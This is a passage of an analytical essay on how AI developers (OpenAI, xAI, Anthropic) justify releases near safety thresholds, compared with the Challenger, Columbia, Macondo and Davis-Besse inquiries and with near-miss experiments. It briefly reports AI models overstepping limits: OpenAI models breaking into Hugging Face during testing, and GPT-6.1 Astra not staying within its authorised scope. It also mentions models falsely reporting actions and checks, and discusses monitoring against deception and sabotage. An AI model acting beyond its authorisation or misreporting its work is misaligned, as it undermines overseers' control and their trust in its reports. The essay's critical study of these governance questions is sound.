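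OpenAI gives no figure for residual risk in the system card and claims no safety margin in cybersecurity. The card summarises a longer internal report, which informed the leadership's decision that the safeguards were sufficient. Outsiders can therefore examine many of the test results but can't check how the leadership got from those results to its decision. OpenAI comes closest to setting a limit in its discussion of monitoring. It promises not to accept further deterioration "beyond a limit" unless it finds new ways to show that a model's good behaviour carries over to new situations. It doesn't say what the limit is, so it could choose one after seeing the next model.

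Distance from a threshold did matter for biology, where OpenAI treated Astra as High and had to show that it wasn't Critical. It used four tests, with cut-offs that it calls preliminary. Astra came closest on a test of predicting which engineered viruses would assemble properly, scoring 0.528 against a cut-off of 0.600. GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 0.529, so the gap hadn't shrunk. But 0.072 is a thin margin, given that the cut-off is preliminary and OpenAI says its tests give only a lower bound on what a model can do.

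### GPT-5.3-Codex and a disputed clause

Seven months earlier, in February 2026, OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model whose safeguards were in dispute. It was the first model that the company chose to treat as High in cybersecurity. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called it "our first model that hits 'high'". The company was more cautious in the model's system card, writing that it had no definitive evidence that the model reached the threshold.

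GPT-5.3-Codex may well have been below the threshold. Irregular's *Model Evaluation* reports that the model completed none of the firm's multi-stage attack scenarios and seemed similar to the two models before it. Irregular called the High rating conservative.

According to OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, the company guarded against misuse by training GPT-5.3-Codex to refuse clearly malicious requests and using classifiers to send suspicious traffic to GPT-5.2, which it considered less capable. If Irregular was right that the two models were about equally good at hacking, the rerouting can't have made much difference to an attacker, but GPT-5.3-Codex hadn't added much danger either.

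The dispute was about a different set of safeguards, meant to stop a model from acting deceptively, sabotaging safety research or hiding what it can do. The Midas Project claimed that the framework required these safeguards for a model rated High in cybersecurity and that OpenAI appeared to have deployed the model without them. The group said this also violated California law. OpenAI told Fortune (2026) that Midas had misread the framework, though it conceded that the wording was "ambiguous". It had added a clarification to the model's safety report that the extra safeguards are necessary only when high cyber ability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to pursue a goal for a long time without help. Former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler and blogger Zvi Mowshowitz concluded that the wording was not ambiguous, according to Gallagher.

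The critics have the better reading. Fortune (2026) later described the requirement as covering "safeguards against misalignment for large-scale internal deployment". That phrase limits the requirement to models that a company uses widely among its own staff, but it doesn't mention autonomy. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 revision by a reader with no stake in the dispute, also interprets the requirement as Midas did, describing cybersecurity as the only category that triggers safeguards against misalignment.

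OpenAI's reading also fits awkwardly with the rest of that revision. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* lists long-range autonomy among OpenAI's "Research Categories", areas that didn't yet meet the company's criteria for tracking and for which it was still developing tests. If autonomy was a condition for the safeguards, OpenAI had made a firm duty depend on something it didn't yet know how to measure. Companies sometimes draft rules that badly, but that isn't the natural way to read this one.

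The word "internal" might have given OpenAI a better defence. If the duty concerns use by its own staff, selling the model to the public doesn't by itself break the rule. But this defence would probably have failed, since OpenAI's engineers use its coding models on a large scale.

OpenAI's argument about the danger is stronger than its argument about the wording of its safety framework. A model that loses track of its plan is unlikely to carry out a serious cyberattack by itself, and Irregular found that GPT-5.3-Codex consistently failed to reason coherently across several stages of an attack. But Gallagher reports that OpenAI said it had no robust way to evaluate long-range autonomy. The company had assumed the model had High cyber ability when it couldn't tell whether it did, and applying the same caution to autonomy would have meant adding the safeguards. Instead, it proceeded as though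 the model had too little autonomy to matter, even though it couldn't properly measure it.

OpenAI probably breached its framework as written, although the expected harm was small. Deep in the safety report, it acknowledged that its measures might not appear to meet the required standard. It could have avoided most of the criticism by publishing the clarification as an amendment before it tested the model. Courts often interpret an unclear contract against the party that drafted it, but no outside body could interpret the framework that way.

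In July, after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during testing, Fortune reported that some experts questioned whether the company had properly implemented the same safeguards. OpenAI said in August that it had concentrated its monitoring on what it considered the riskiest work. The break-in shows that a model acting beyond its instructions during internal work, the kind of danger the clause addressed, was a practical problem less than six months after OpenAI said the clause didn't apply. These reports don't show that leaving out safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex led to the break-in.

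### Grok Code Fast 1 and the scope of a limit

xAI avoided vague wording by setting a number, but it still ended up in a dispute about what its rule covered. A week after publishing its 50% limit on dishonest answers in the MASK test in August 2025, xAI released Grok Code Fast 1 with a score of 71.9%, according to Gallagher. xAI's justification was that it had designed the model for coding, so the limit didn't apply.

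The model exceeded the 50% limit by almost 22 points, which is too much to attribute to bad luck in testing. It would also have been hard to call that limit conservative.

xAI's reply has some merit. Programmers rarely give a coding tool the reasons to lie that MASK uses, such as instructions to promote a product, so a bad score may reveal little about how the tool behaves in ordinary use.

But programmers also rely on a coding model to tell the truth about its own work, such as whether it ran the tests or deleted a file. OpenAI measured this in Astra, and the system card covers false reports of completed actions and of checks that the model never made. Gallagher adds that the risk of losing control of a model is arguably greater when it acts on a computer than when it only chats. xAI could reasonably have replaced MASK with a test of honesty in coding that had its own limit, which would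 have been much better than saying the existing limit didn't apply.

The timing also counts against xAI. It released the model one week after publishing the limit, so it must have been close to finishing the model when it wrote the limit. If xAI thought coding models were different, it could have said so in the framework, and few people would have objected. Gallagher describes the limit as a plain condition for deployment, which would make this a clearer breach than OpenAI's.

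xAI later released Grok 4.1 Thinking with a score of 49%. Gallagher calls this an "honesty rate", but she also describes it as just below the threshold, so she presumably means the share of dishonest answers. The model passed, although test error could account for so small a gap. Because xAI had set no alert threshold below 50%, a score of 49% didn't oblige it to do anything.

### Models that developers held back

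Some models never reached general release, or reached it late. Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview to selected partners in 2026. In September, Reuters cited a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra's public release, planned for October, because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests.

These decisions count against the view that developers will always find a reason to release. Both companies were competing for customers, and they earn much less from a finished model if hardly anyone can buy it. The decisions are weaker evidence that the capability thresholds work, because GPT-6.1 Astra's reported problem was how it behaved, and capability thresholds cover only what a model is able to do. Whether a model is above or below a threshold doesn't show whether it will follow its instructions.

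Restricting a model to partners is a fairly strong safeguard against misuse. A company can check a few dozen organisations far more carefully than millions of customers, and it can withdraw the model quickly if something goes wrong. The restriction protects less against a model acting on its own, which could happen as easily on a partner's computers as on anyone else's. It is also usually temporary. In August, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were taking measures such as releasing models to select partners first and slowing some releases, "but neither is stopping".

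A developer that holds a model back from customers can still use it internally, and there is a reasonable case for doing so. The company knows its staff and can monitor what they do, and criminals outside the company can't send the model requests. The company also learns how the model behaves before anyone else depends on it. OpenAI says its internal use of Astra shaped the safeguards the model launched with.

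A company's own testers may use a less protected version of a model than the one it sells. OpenAI was testing without its production safeguards when the Hugging Face break-in happened, and it believes the safeguards would have prevented the break-in. An internal model may also have access to valuable assets, such as the company's code and the systems that train its successors. A rule that covers only public release would not address these risks.

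OpenAI's framework requires safeguards for internal use of a Critical model, and the company tightened them for Astra. Staff could use the model widely only after it had passed alignment tests and then gone through a period of restricted use. The monitoring system pages the safety, security and research teams if it detects a likely violation of a critical security boundary. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. This rule rightly stops work unless someone can show that it is safe, but OpenAI applied no comparable rule to the release itself.

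### How often margin carried the argument

OpenAI publicly defended Astra by citing the model's safeguards and GPT-5.3-Codex by citing its own interpretation of a clause, while xAI said that its limit didn't cover Grok Code Fast 1. None of these defences relied mainly on margin. OpenAI came closest to arguing from margin when it used biology scores to show that Astra was below Critical in that area. Irregular's description of the High rating as conservative may also have made the missing safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex seem less serious, but OpenAI's reported defence did not depend on it.

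Arguments about how far a model was from a threshold were much more common when the developer said the model hadn't crossed it, as with Claude Opus 4.5. The frameworks help explain this. While a crossing is in doubt, a company has to say how far the model is from the threshold. Once it accepts the crossing, it has to judge whether the safeguards are good enough, and spare margin is no evidence of that. It could still argue that the threshold was set so cautiously that it can skip the safeguards, but it would be admitting that it had breached its framework.

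A developer can in effect raise a threshold without admitting it by reinterpreting the rule. When OpenAI interpreted its framework to require long-range autonomy before safeguards applied, a model had to be more dangerous than before to trigger them. OpenAI never had to argue that the old threshold was too low or say how much room there was above it. A developer that argues from margin at least makes a claim about danger that others can test.

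We can't estimate from these cases how often developers rely on margin. Even in a random sample of three releases, finding no arguments from margin would be compatible with a true share as high as 63%, at 95% confidence. These releases also weren't randomly sampled. The disputes over GPT-5.3-Codex and Grok Code Fast 1 are well known partly because the Midas Project looks for broken commitments, so it will tend to find arguments about wording. OpenAI chose what to publish about Astra, and a company would rather tell the public about its safeguards than say that its threshold had room to spare. If its staff made that argument in an internal report, outsiders wouldn't know. Outsiders know even less about models that a developer uses only internally, and a company that never published a threshold can't appear in the sample.

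## What accident inquiries found about arguments from margin

Accident investigators can see the kind of internal arguments that AI companies rarely publish. They can demand memos and question the people who wrote them, and they already know how the decisions turned out. Inquiries into two lost Space Shuttles, an oil well blowout and a corroded nuclear reactor all describe an organisation that exceeded a limit, or asked to delay checking one, because it believed it had enough margin.

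### How Challenger's O-rings acquired a margin

The Space Shuttle *Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing the seven people on board. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of its two solid-fuel boosters. The contractor, Morton Thiokol, built the boosters from steel segments and sealed each joint with two rubber O-rings about a quarter of an inch thick. The second ring was a backup, and Thiokol relied on a layer of putty to shield both from the burning fuel.

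The original limit was zero erosion. According to *An Accident Rooted in History*, by the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, neither NASA nor Thiokol expected hot gas to touch the O-rings. But on the Shuttle's second flight, in November 1981, gas eroded one of them to a depth of 0.053 inches. Nobody reported this at the most senior review before the next flight.

After a flight in February 1984 came back with more damage, Thiokol calculated that gas could erode a ring by at most 0.090 inches. In a laboratory test, a ring with 0.095 inches missing had still sealed under high pressure. NASA's most senior review board approved the next flight on this basis, and erosion became an accepted possibility.

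A second test showed that a ring would still seal with 0.125 inches cut out of it, which made the margin look bigger. How much bigger depended on the amount of erosion officials compared that figure with.

| Depth of the cut in the test | Erosion used for comparison | Resulting factor |
|---|---|---|
| 0.095 inches (ring still sealed) | 0.090 inches, the most that Thiokol predicted | 1.06 |
| 0.125 inches (ring still sealed) | 0.090 inches, the most that Thiokol predicted | 1.4 |
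| 0.125 inches (ring still sealed) | 0.053 inches, the worst so far in a joint between segments | 2.4 |
| One full radius (ring failed) | One-third of the radius, on a flight in January 1985 | 3 |

Lawrence Mulloy, who ran the booster project at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, told the Presidential Commission that the factor was two and a half. A Commission staff member replied that NASA had relied on 0.090 and 0.095 in its flight reviews, a margin of about 5%, and Mulloy agreed.

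The larger factors come from comparing the test with damage that had already happened, so relying on them means assuming that the next flight won't be worse than the last. Comparing the test with the predicted maximum makes more sense, but the argument then depends on the accuracy of the prediction.

That prediction failed in April 1985. On one flight, gas eroded the first ring of the joint between a booster and its nozzle by 0.171 inches, when Thiokol's latest model had predicted at most 0.070 inches. The ring never sealed. The backup ring eroded too, but it held. Mulloy explained that the model applied only if the first ring sealed. Sally Ride, an astronaut on the Commission, suggested to him that if the analysis was wrong for the nozzle joint, NASA should at least have doubted it for the joints between segments.

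NASA blamed the leak check, in which technicians blow air between the two rings after assembly. At low pressure, the putty could hide a ring that wasn't sealing, so NASA raised the pressure. But the stronger blast also punched holes in the putty, which let gas reach the rings. The share of flights with nozzle ring problems rose from 12% to 56% after the first increase in pressure and to 88% after the second. Witnesses from both organisations said they had known the check could cause erosion. They accepted a higher risk of erosion to reduce the risk of missing a faulty seal, and both risks affected the same rings.

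In July 1985 Mulloy placed a "launch constraint" on the Shuttle because of the nozzle damage. Under Marshall's rules, the Shuttle couldn't launch until engineers had fixed the problem or had sufficient reason to think it wouldn't recur. He then waived the constraint for every flight, six times in a row before *Challenger*'s last.

### The night before the launch

The forecast for 28 January was far colder than for any earlier launch. Thiokol's engineers worried that the cold would make the rubber rings too stiff to fill the gap in time, and their vice president recommended waiting until the rings were at 53°F (12°C) or above, the lowest temperature at which the Shuttle had flown. At launch, the joints were at about 31°F.

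*The Contributing Cause of The Accident*, by the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, reproduces testimony about the telephone conference that followed. George Hardy, a senior Marshall engineer, said he was appalled by Thiokol's recommendation but wouldn't launch against it. Mulloy objected that Thiokol was inventing a new launch rule on the eve of a launch, and that under it the Shuttle might not fly until April.

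Thiokol's managers then talked privately for half an hour and discussed the margin again. Jerry Mason, the most senior of them, testified that the test in which a ring had sealed with 0.125 inches missing was an important point in this discussion. He accepted that a cold ring might move into place more slowly and erode somewhat, but the test suggested that it could still seal. The managers overruled their engineers and recommended launching.

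The test was poor evidence that a damaged ring would seal in the cold. According to Mulloy, NASA and Thiokol had tested damaged rings at ordinary temperatures. They had also run two tests at 30°F, but in a test device instead of a real joint. Nobody had shown that a ring that was both damaged and cold would seal in a joint that was bending open. Engineers had measured the margin for erosion, but it was now being used to cover stiffness from the cold as well, so the same margin was counted twice.

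The managers also had the data to see that the cold mattered, but they looked only at the flights on which rings had been damaged, and those flights showed no clear pattern. The Presidential Commission included the undamaged flights and found that the rings had suffered heat damage on all four flights at 63°F or below, but on only three of the 20 at 66°F or above. If temperature made no difference, the chance that all four cold flights would be among the seven damaged ones would be about 1 in 300. The data were a strong warning, although this figure somewhat overstates the evidence because the Commission chose where to divide the flights after seeing the results.

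Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers who opposed the Challenger launch, testified that the burden of proof had switched. Thiokol normally had to show NASA that its boosters were ready, but that night the engineers felt they had to prove that the boosters would fail. Robert Lund, the vice president who had first recommended waiting, remembered it the same way: "We couldn't prove absolutely that that motor wouldn't work."

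Poor data counts against whichever side must prove its case, so a margin argument is particularly likely to succeed when the people who want to stop must show that no margin remains. Thiokol's engineers urged caution because they had no experience of launches below 53°F, but they lost the argument because that same lack of experience left them unable to show that the margin had gone.

### Feynman's objection

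In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, Appendix F of the Rogers Commission's report, the physicist and commission member Richard Feynman rejected the idea that the O-rings had any safety margin. Officials had claimed a safety factor of three because erosion on the January 1985 flight reached only a third of the ring's radius, and a ring failed only when it was cut to the depth of its full radius.

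Feynman compared the O-ring with a beam in a bridge. Engineers design a bridge to carry a certain load without cracking, and they may make it strong enough for three times that load in case of heavier traffic or flaws in the steel. If the ordinary load cracks a beam a third of the way through, the bridge is still standing, but in Feynman's view it has no safety factor, rather than a safety factor of three, because the design has already failed.

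His point also follows from Hansson's definition of a safety factor, which counts only loads that do no damage. Ordinary launches were already damaging the rings, so the factor was below 1. NASA got a factor of 3 by measuring how far the damage was from total failure, a margin that engineers normally don't plan to use.

The objection is also that no one knew why erosion varied from flight to flight, so there was no reason to think that the next case couldn't be three times as bad. Thiokol's formula for predicting erosion was little help. Feynman found that it came from fitting a curve to data, and that some data points were twice the value on the curve and others half. Given that scatter alone, erosion predicted to reach at most 0.090 inches could reach 0.180, and NASA had shown a ring to seal only with cuts up to 0.125 inches deep.

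Feynman thought that officials took too much comfort from earlier successes, and he compared this to Russian roulette, where surviving the first shot is little evidence that the next will be safe. Working engineers put the chance of losing a Shuttle at roughly 1 in 100 per flight, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000. The chance of completing the first 24 flights safely was 79% if the engineers were right and almost 100% if the managers were, so nobody could tell from those 24 successes which estimate was correct.

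Feynman accepted that engineers can sometimes rely on the distance between damage and failure. The US aviation regulator counted any crack in a turbine blade as a failure, but it was considering a rule that would give credit for the time a crack takes to grow until the blade breaks. The rule would apply only to thoroughly tested materials, within a known range of experience, and after careful analysis with established models. None of these conditions held for the Shuttle's main engines.

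Feynman describes how NASA claimed a safety margin for turbine blades that had cracked. Under the original rule, NASA could certify an engine part for a given running time if two samples had run for twice as long without failing. When blades in a fuel pump turbine cracked after the equivalent of 1,375 seconds at full power, NASA made 1,375 seconds the limit. It defended this limit by pointing to one turbine that had run for 3,800 seconds without cracks, because half of that time, 1,900 seconds, was above the limit. But two other turbines that had run at least as long had 17 cracked blades between them, and later tests found cracks at 1,150 seconds.

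NASA then argued that only a completely broken blade counted as a failure. By that definition no engine had ever failed, and cracks were a maintenance issue, because crews could look for them between flights. Feynman granted that this might be true, but he asked how anyone knew that a crack would always grow slowly enough for crews to find it before the blade broke.

Feynman's objection applies only partly to AI. An eroded O-ring was a sign that the engineers had misunderstood the joint, but developers expect their models to become more capable, so crossing a threshold isn't evidence of a misunderstanding. The turbine blades are a closer comparison. When Claude Opus 4.5 exceeded several benchmark limits, Anthropic relied instead on whether the model could do a researcher's whole job. Anthropic had at least defined the threshold that way before the test, whereas NASA changed its definition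 of failure after the blades had cracked.

### Did the managers break the rules?

The sociologist Diane Vaughan gave the best-known explanation of how NASA came to accept the damage. In her 1996 book, *The Challenger Launch Decision*, she called the process the normalisation of deviance. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* describes it as departures from a norm, such as a safety rule, becoming ingrained in an organisation.

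In Vaughan's account, each round began with a warning sign, such as an eroded ring. Engineers officially recognised it as a risk, studied it, applied a fix or found a reason to think the damage would stay within bounds, and formally accepted the risk. After the Shuttle flew and came back, the accepted damage became the starting point for judging the next warning. In small steps, NASA went from no erosion to a little erosion of the first ring, and eventually to flights on which gas had damaged the backup ring too.

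Vaughan's most controversial claim is that the managers mostly followed the rules. Mulloy's testimony to the Presidential Commission fits this. He said the cold violated none of the formal launch criteria because none of them covered the temperature of the joints, so he believed he needed no waiver and could settle the question at his own level. NASA had also documented earlier departures from its requirements. In 1982 it stopped counting the second ring as a reliable backup, which conflicted with a requirement that important systems survive the failure of one part, and officials signed a waiver.

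If Vaughan is right, punishing rule-breakers wouldn't have prevented the Challenger accident. In *Rational Choice, Situated Action, and the Social Control of Organizations*, she argues against the theory that organisations weigh the gains of misconduct against the penalties. Managers who believe they are complying have no misconduct to weigh, so a heavier penalty won't deter them. AHRQ PSNet's *The Challenger Launch Decision* (2005), a short summary for people who work on patient safety, notes that she looks beyond the usual explanation of schedule pressure. She blames departments that didn't share what they knew and a culture that explained away unwelcome test results.

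*Power to Explore*, NASA's history of the Marshall centre, is even more favourable to the managers. Its chapter *The Challenger Accident* says they had studied the joints carefully, believed them safe, and told their superiors so. It stresses that every full test firing of the motor during development had gone well, and that these successes outweighed a few bad results from pressure tests. An official history is likely to be biased towards the centre, but the managers' belief seems to have been sincere. One NASA official told the Presidential Commission that the boosters had seemed "one of the least worrisome things we had in the program."

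The successful test firings were weaker evidence than they looked, because the joints NASA tested were better protected than the ones it flew. After assembling a test motor, engineers crawled inside and packed extra putty into the gaps, which nobody did for a real launch.

The main criticism of Vaughan is that she lets individuals off too lightly. In *The "Cog in the Machine" Manifesto: The Banality and the Inevitability of Evil*, a review of her book, Robert Allinson objects to portraying people as cogs in a machine. If the organisation made the decision all but inevitable, it's hard to hold anyone responsible for it, or to see why anyone should try harder next time.

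The record gives this criticism some support. NASA's rules required its centres to report launch constraints to the level of management above Mulloy's, but this rule was broken. The Presidential Commission found that managers at that level apparently didn't know about the constraint on the boosters. The damage also hadn't come to seem normal to everyone. Marshall engineers called the joint design "completely unacceptable" in 1979. Boisjoly warned Thiokol's head of engineering in July 1985 that the same failure in a joint between segments could kill people. Robert Ebeling, another Thiokol manager, thought the company should stop shipping motors until it had fixed the problem, though he admitted he hadn't told the right people.

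Vaughan seems to be right about how the managers decided to launch, and her account can explain their behaviour without excusing it. She is less convincing if she means that nobody could have known better, because several of the people who understood the joints best were still alarmed by damage that the managers had come to see as normal.

An organisation can avoid breaches for years by properly approving each small departure from its standard, and still end up far from where it started. This complicates the distinction between a crossing and a breach. Anthropic has warned of a similar danger in its own tests, which it calls a "frog-boiling effect".

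### Columbia and the foam

NASA lost a second Shuttle, *Columbia*, on 1 February 2003. A piece of insulating foam weighing about 1.7 pounds had come off the fuel tank during launch and broken a hole in the front edge of the left wing. When the Shuttle re-entered the atmosphere 16 days later, hot gas entered the wing, and all seven astronauts died.

NASA's specifications didn't allow the external tank to shed debris that could endanger the Shuttle. But *Columbia* returned from the first Shuttle mission with hundreds of tiles that needed replacing, and the Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that foam had come loose on more than 80% of the flights for which it had usable pictures. Crews repaired the tiles after each landing. Over time, managers came to treat foam strikes as a maintenance matter that affected how long it took to prepare for the next flight, much as NASA had done with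 cracked turbine blades.

The last chance to reverse this came in October 2002, when a large piece of foam hit one of the boosters. Managers could have classed it as an in-flight anomaly, which would have required them to resolve it. Instead they asked for a study, and a flight readiness review cleared the next mission, concluding that the tank was safe to fly with no added risk mainly because earlier Shuttles had come home despite losing foam. The study was still unfinished when *Columbia* launched.

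Engineers then made a more technical margin argument during the mission. They used a computer model called Crater to estimate the damage from the strike, and it predicted a hole deeper than the tiles were thick. They discounted the result, partly because Crater usually overestimated damage. But that pattern came from tests with pieces of foam hundreds of times smaller, and it may not hold for large pieces. The foam had also hit the carbon panels at the front of the wing rather than the tiles. When the Board's investigators later fired a similar piece at such a panel, it made a hole about 16 inches across.

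The Board concluded that NASA had repeated the pattern of *Challenger*, and described that pattern using Vaughan's concept. The conclusion is weaker confirmation of her theory than it may seem, because Vaughan worked with the Board and helped write that part of its report. But the facts about the foam don't depend on her theory.

### Macondo and the drilling margin

In oil drilling, the "margin" is the gap between the mud weight needed to control a well and the mud weight that fractures the rock. Drillers fill a well with heavy mud, and its weight holds back the oil and gas. If the mud is too light, oil and gas push into the well. If it is too heavy, it fractures the rock and leaks away, which may leave too little mud to hold back the oil and gas. The margin often shrinks as a well gets deeper.

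In 2010, American rules required a company to state a safe drilling margin in its permit application and to suspend drilling if it couldn't maintain that margin. The usual margin was half a pound per gallon of mud, and the regulator wrote that figure into a rule after the accident.

BP was drilling the Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico from the rig *Deepwater Horizon*. On 9 April 2010, at a depth of 18,193 feet, the drilling mud fractured the rock and began to leak away. The crew plugged the fractures with thick fluid. BP's engineers then drilled another 167 feet and stopped, well short of the planned 20,200 feet. A BP geologist explained a few days later that they had run out of drilling margin. Holding back one layer of rock required mud heavier than 14 pounds per gallon, and another layer in the same stretch of open hole couldn't withstand much more than that.

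The regulator, then called the Minerals Management Service, had approved the permit, but BP's staff decided to drill the last stretch. Their evidence that they could do so was essentially that the mud had stopped leaking. The regulator's successor later cited BP for failing to suspend drilling when it could no longer maintain the margin in its permit.

The well blew out on 20 April and killed eleven people. Investigators traced the blowout to cement that failed to seal the bottom of the well and to a pressure test that the crew and BP's supervisors misread. It would be unfair to blame the blowout directly on the last 167 feet, which the crew drilled without losing control. BP deserves some credit for stopping drilling when it did.

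The narrow margin still mattered, because BP had to cement the well without fracturing the rock again. According to the presidential commission on the spill, BP's engineers pumped a small volume of cement at a low rate and used a lighter mix containing nitrogen. Each choice protected the rock but made a good seal less likely. An organisation that uses up a margin at one stage may get through that stage safely but have few good options at the next.

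### Davis-Besse and the postponed inspection

The operator of the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio asked for permission before going past the limit. In 2001, inspectors at another plant found dangerous cracks in the metal nozzles that pass through the reactor vessel's lid. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) asked the plants most at risk, including Davis-Besse, to inspect their nozzles by 31 December. Davis-Besse's licence allowed no leakage through the vessel wall.

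The operator, FirstEnergy, wanted to wait until the plant's refuelling shutdown at the end of March 2002. It claimed that any cracks would grow too slowly to become dangerous before then, and that its earlier inspections of the lid had found no sign of leaking nozzles. NRC staff drafted an order to shut the plant down but never issued it. They accepted a compromise date of 16 February, and FirstEnergy promised extra precautions, including running the reactor slightly cooler.

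When workers finally inspected the lid and began repairs, they found a hole about the size of a football. Cooling water containing boric acid had leaked through a cracked nozzle and eaten through about six inches of steel. The water was held in only by a thin stainless steel lining, which its designers had never meant to hold the pressure.

FirstEnergy's crack calculations could have been correct and the plant still unsafe, because they addressed the wrong danger. The company had estimated how long a nozzle would take to break off, while acid was dissolving the lid around it. The case illustrates Hansson's point that a safety factor usually protects against one type of failure.

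The inspections were no better as evidence, because crusts of dried boric acid had covered parts of the lid and inspectors couldn't have seen whether the nozzles beneath them were leaking. In 2006 FirstEnergy's nuclear subsidiary admitted in an agreement with prosecutors that employees had knowingly given the regulator false information, and it paid $28 million. Vaughan's account of managers who sincerely believed in their margin therefore doesn't fit every case.

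The NRC's Inspector General also criticised the regulator. He found that a wish to spare FirstEnergy the cost of an early shutdown had largely driven the decision, and that the NRC seemed to want absolute proof of danger before it would close a plant, although the legal test was whether it had reasonable assurance of safety. Boisjoly described the same reversal of the burden of proof, but here a public regulator made it, so having an outside decision-maker does not guarantee against it. Under Anthropic's former rule that a model must be "sufficiently far" below a threshold, by contrast, missing evidence counted against release.

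FirstEnergy was right in the narrow sense that no accident happened before 16 February. The NRC later estimated that the lining might have lasted another 2 to 13 months. If the hole had been slightly smaller, or a repair crew had not noticed a loose nozzle, people might now cite Davis-Besse as an example of a regulator sensibly allowing a short delay.

### The uses of margin that nobody investigates

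Inquiries study failures, so their findings are limited evidence about arguments from margin in general. Suppose that 1,000 organisations exceed a limit because they believe they have margin, and five of them have serious accidents. Investigators will write five reports, each describing a mistaken belief in margin. Someone who read them could conclude that such beliefs are nearly always wrong, even though 995 of the organisations had no serious accident. Some of those 995 were right about their margin and others were lucky, but nobody investigates which.

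The *Challenger* papers include a few uneventful cases. In 1984, an engineer from another contractor told Mulloy that gas had also broken through the putty to reach the O-rings of the Titan rocket, which had flown with more than a thousand such joints and no failures, but he still recommended studying the problem. Feynman found that NASA had also loosened the rules for the Shuttle's main engines, in much the same way as for the boosters, yet all three engines worked perfectly on *Challenger*'s last flight. He described the engines' cracked blades in Appendix F, which probably would not have been written if the boosters had held.

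Hindsight is another problem. Power to Explore argues that the investigations tended to "read history backwards" and ignored the good news about the joints. Any large project produces worried memos, and picking out the ones that came true after an accident could well make the managers look more careless than they were. But nobody needed hindsight to see how small the margin was. The figures of 0.090 and 0.095 inches, only 5% apart, were in NASA's records nearly two years before the accident.

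The inquiries are therefore much better evidence of how these arguments go wrong than of how often they do. In the *Challenger*, *Columbia* and Davis-Besse cases, the organisation took evidence of margin from one set of conditions and applied it to another, a fault that can be identified without hindsight. NASA tested damaged O-rings at warm temperatures but launched *Challenger* in the cold, and for *Columbia* it relied on a model built on small pieces of foam to assess a large one. At Davis-Besse, FirstEnergy calculated how fast cracks would grow, but the damage came from acid. Macondo fits less well, because BP knew that its margin was nearly gone.

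A company that wants to rely on a margin can check for this fault beforehand by asking whether its tests covered the conditions it is about to enter. An AI developer, for example, might find that it tested a model without the tools customers will give it. To learn how often people misjudge margins, researchers would also need to observe decisions that turned out well, as they can in experiments on near misses.

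## What experiments and field studies show about tolerated limits

A near miss is an event that could easily have ended in disaster but, by luck, didn't. Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley of Georgetown University's business school have run a series of experiments on how people respond to them.

### How people judge a lucky escape

In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) asked students and NASA employees and contractors to rate a project manager whose decisions led to a successful mission, a near miss or a failure. Both groups rated the manager about as highly after a near miss as after a success, but significantly differently after a failure.

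Someone who cared only about the quality of the decisions, and thought them equally good, would rate the manager the same in all three cases. So the participants may have been too kind to the lucky manager, too hard on the unlucky one, or both, and the ratings alone don't show which.

The second set of studies is more informative because it measured choices. In one, Dillon and Tinsley gave everyone the same data about failures but gave only one group an extra paragraph about near misses. People in that group tended to choose the riskier option.

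These people felt safer, but they hadn't necessarily lowered their estimate of the probability of failure. Dillon and Tinsley therefore distinguish perceived risk, how dangerous something feels, from calculated risk, the estimated probability of failure. AI companies explain their decisions in written risk reports. After several uneventful releases, a committee could leave the estimate in its report unchanged and still become more willing to accept that risk.

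### When a safe outcome is evidence of safety

Feeling safer after a good outcome is sometimes reasonable. Suppose engineers think a seal leaks on either 1% or 20% of flights, with both rates equally likely, and that half of all leaks destroy the vehicle. The chance of losing the next flight is then about 5.3%.

If that flight returns without a leak, the engineers should lower their estimate of the risk on the next flight to about 4.7%. If it returns after a leak, they should nearly double the estimate, to about 9.5%, because a leak is much more likely if seals leak often. Someone who counts both returns as successes will wrongly lower the estimate after the leak.

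A company that has released a model past a safety threshold and seen no harm for six months needs to know why. Perhaps nobody tried to misuse the model, in which case the six months provide little evidence of what it can do. Perhaps people tried and the filters stopped them, which is good evidence that the filters work. Or perhaps someone got dangerous help from the model and then made a mistake in the laboratory, which should alarm the company. Outsiders cannot tell these cases apart, and the company itself may be unable to tell the first from the third.

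Weeks of uneventful public use reassured METR about Claude Opus 4.6. This is decent evidence about misbehaviour that users would quickly notice, but much weaker evidence about rare or well-hidden harm.

### Luck with coins

Dillon and Tinsley wrote or co-wrote most of the near-miss experiments, so related evidence from other researchers is useful. *People calibrate future expectations to past performance when predicting transparently random events* (Roberts, Hastie and Todorov, 2025) reports five experiments with more than 12,000 people. Participants guessed the results of five fair coin tosses, and two of the experiments used a real coin. Scores depended only on luck, so participants had no reason to conclude anything from a good one.

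Participants still treated their past success as a sign of how well they would guess later. When asked how many of 20 further tosses they expected to guess correctly, they gave answers that rose by between 0.67 and 1.20 for each earlier success, although the best forecast was always 10. In three of the experiments they also chose among six bets, from a sure 25 cents up to $8 for guessing five out of five. Each earlier success moved the average choice up by 0.10 to 0.17 of a step, so people with five lucky guesses chose, on average, less than one step higher than people with none.

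That is a small effect on behaviour, and a simpler yes-or-no measure of risk-taking in the first experiment showed no effect. Bad luck seemed to discourage people more than good luck encouraged them. People who understood probability better were more pessimistic overall, but their luck affected them about as strongly as it affected everyone else, so a company shouldn't assume that knowing statistics makes its staff immune.

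The experiments show that people find meaning in lucky results even when they know the results are luck. A release committee can usually believe much more easily than someone guessing coin flips that its own skill explains a good result. The experiments don't replicate the near-miss studies, though, since a wrong guess about a coin endangers nobody.

### The same escape described as a warning

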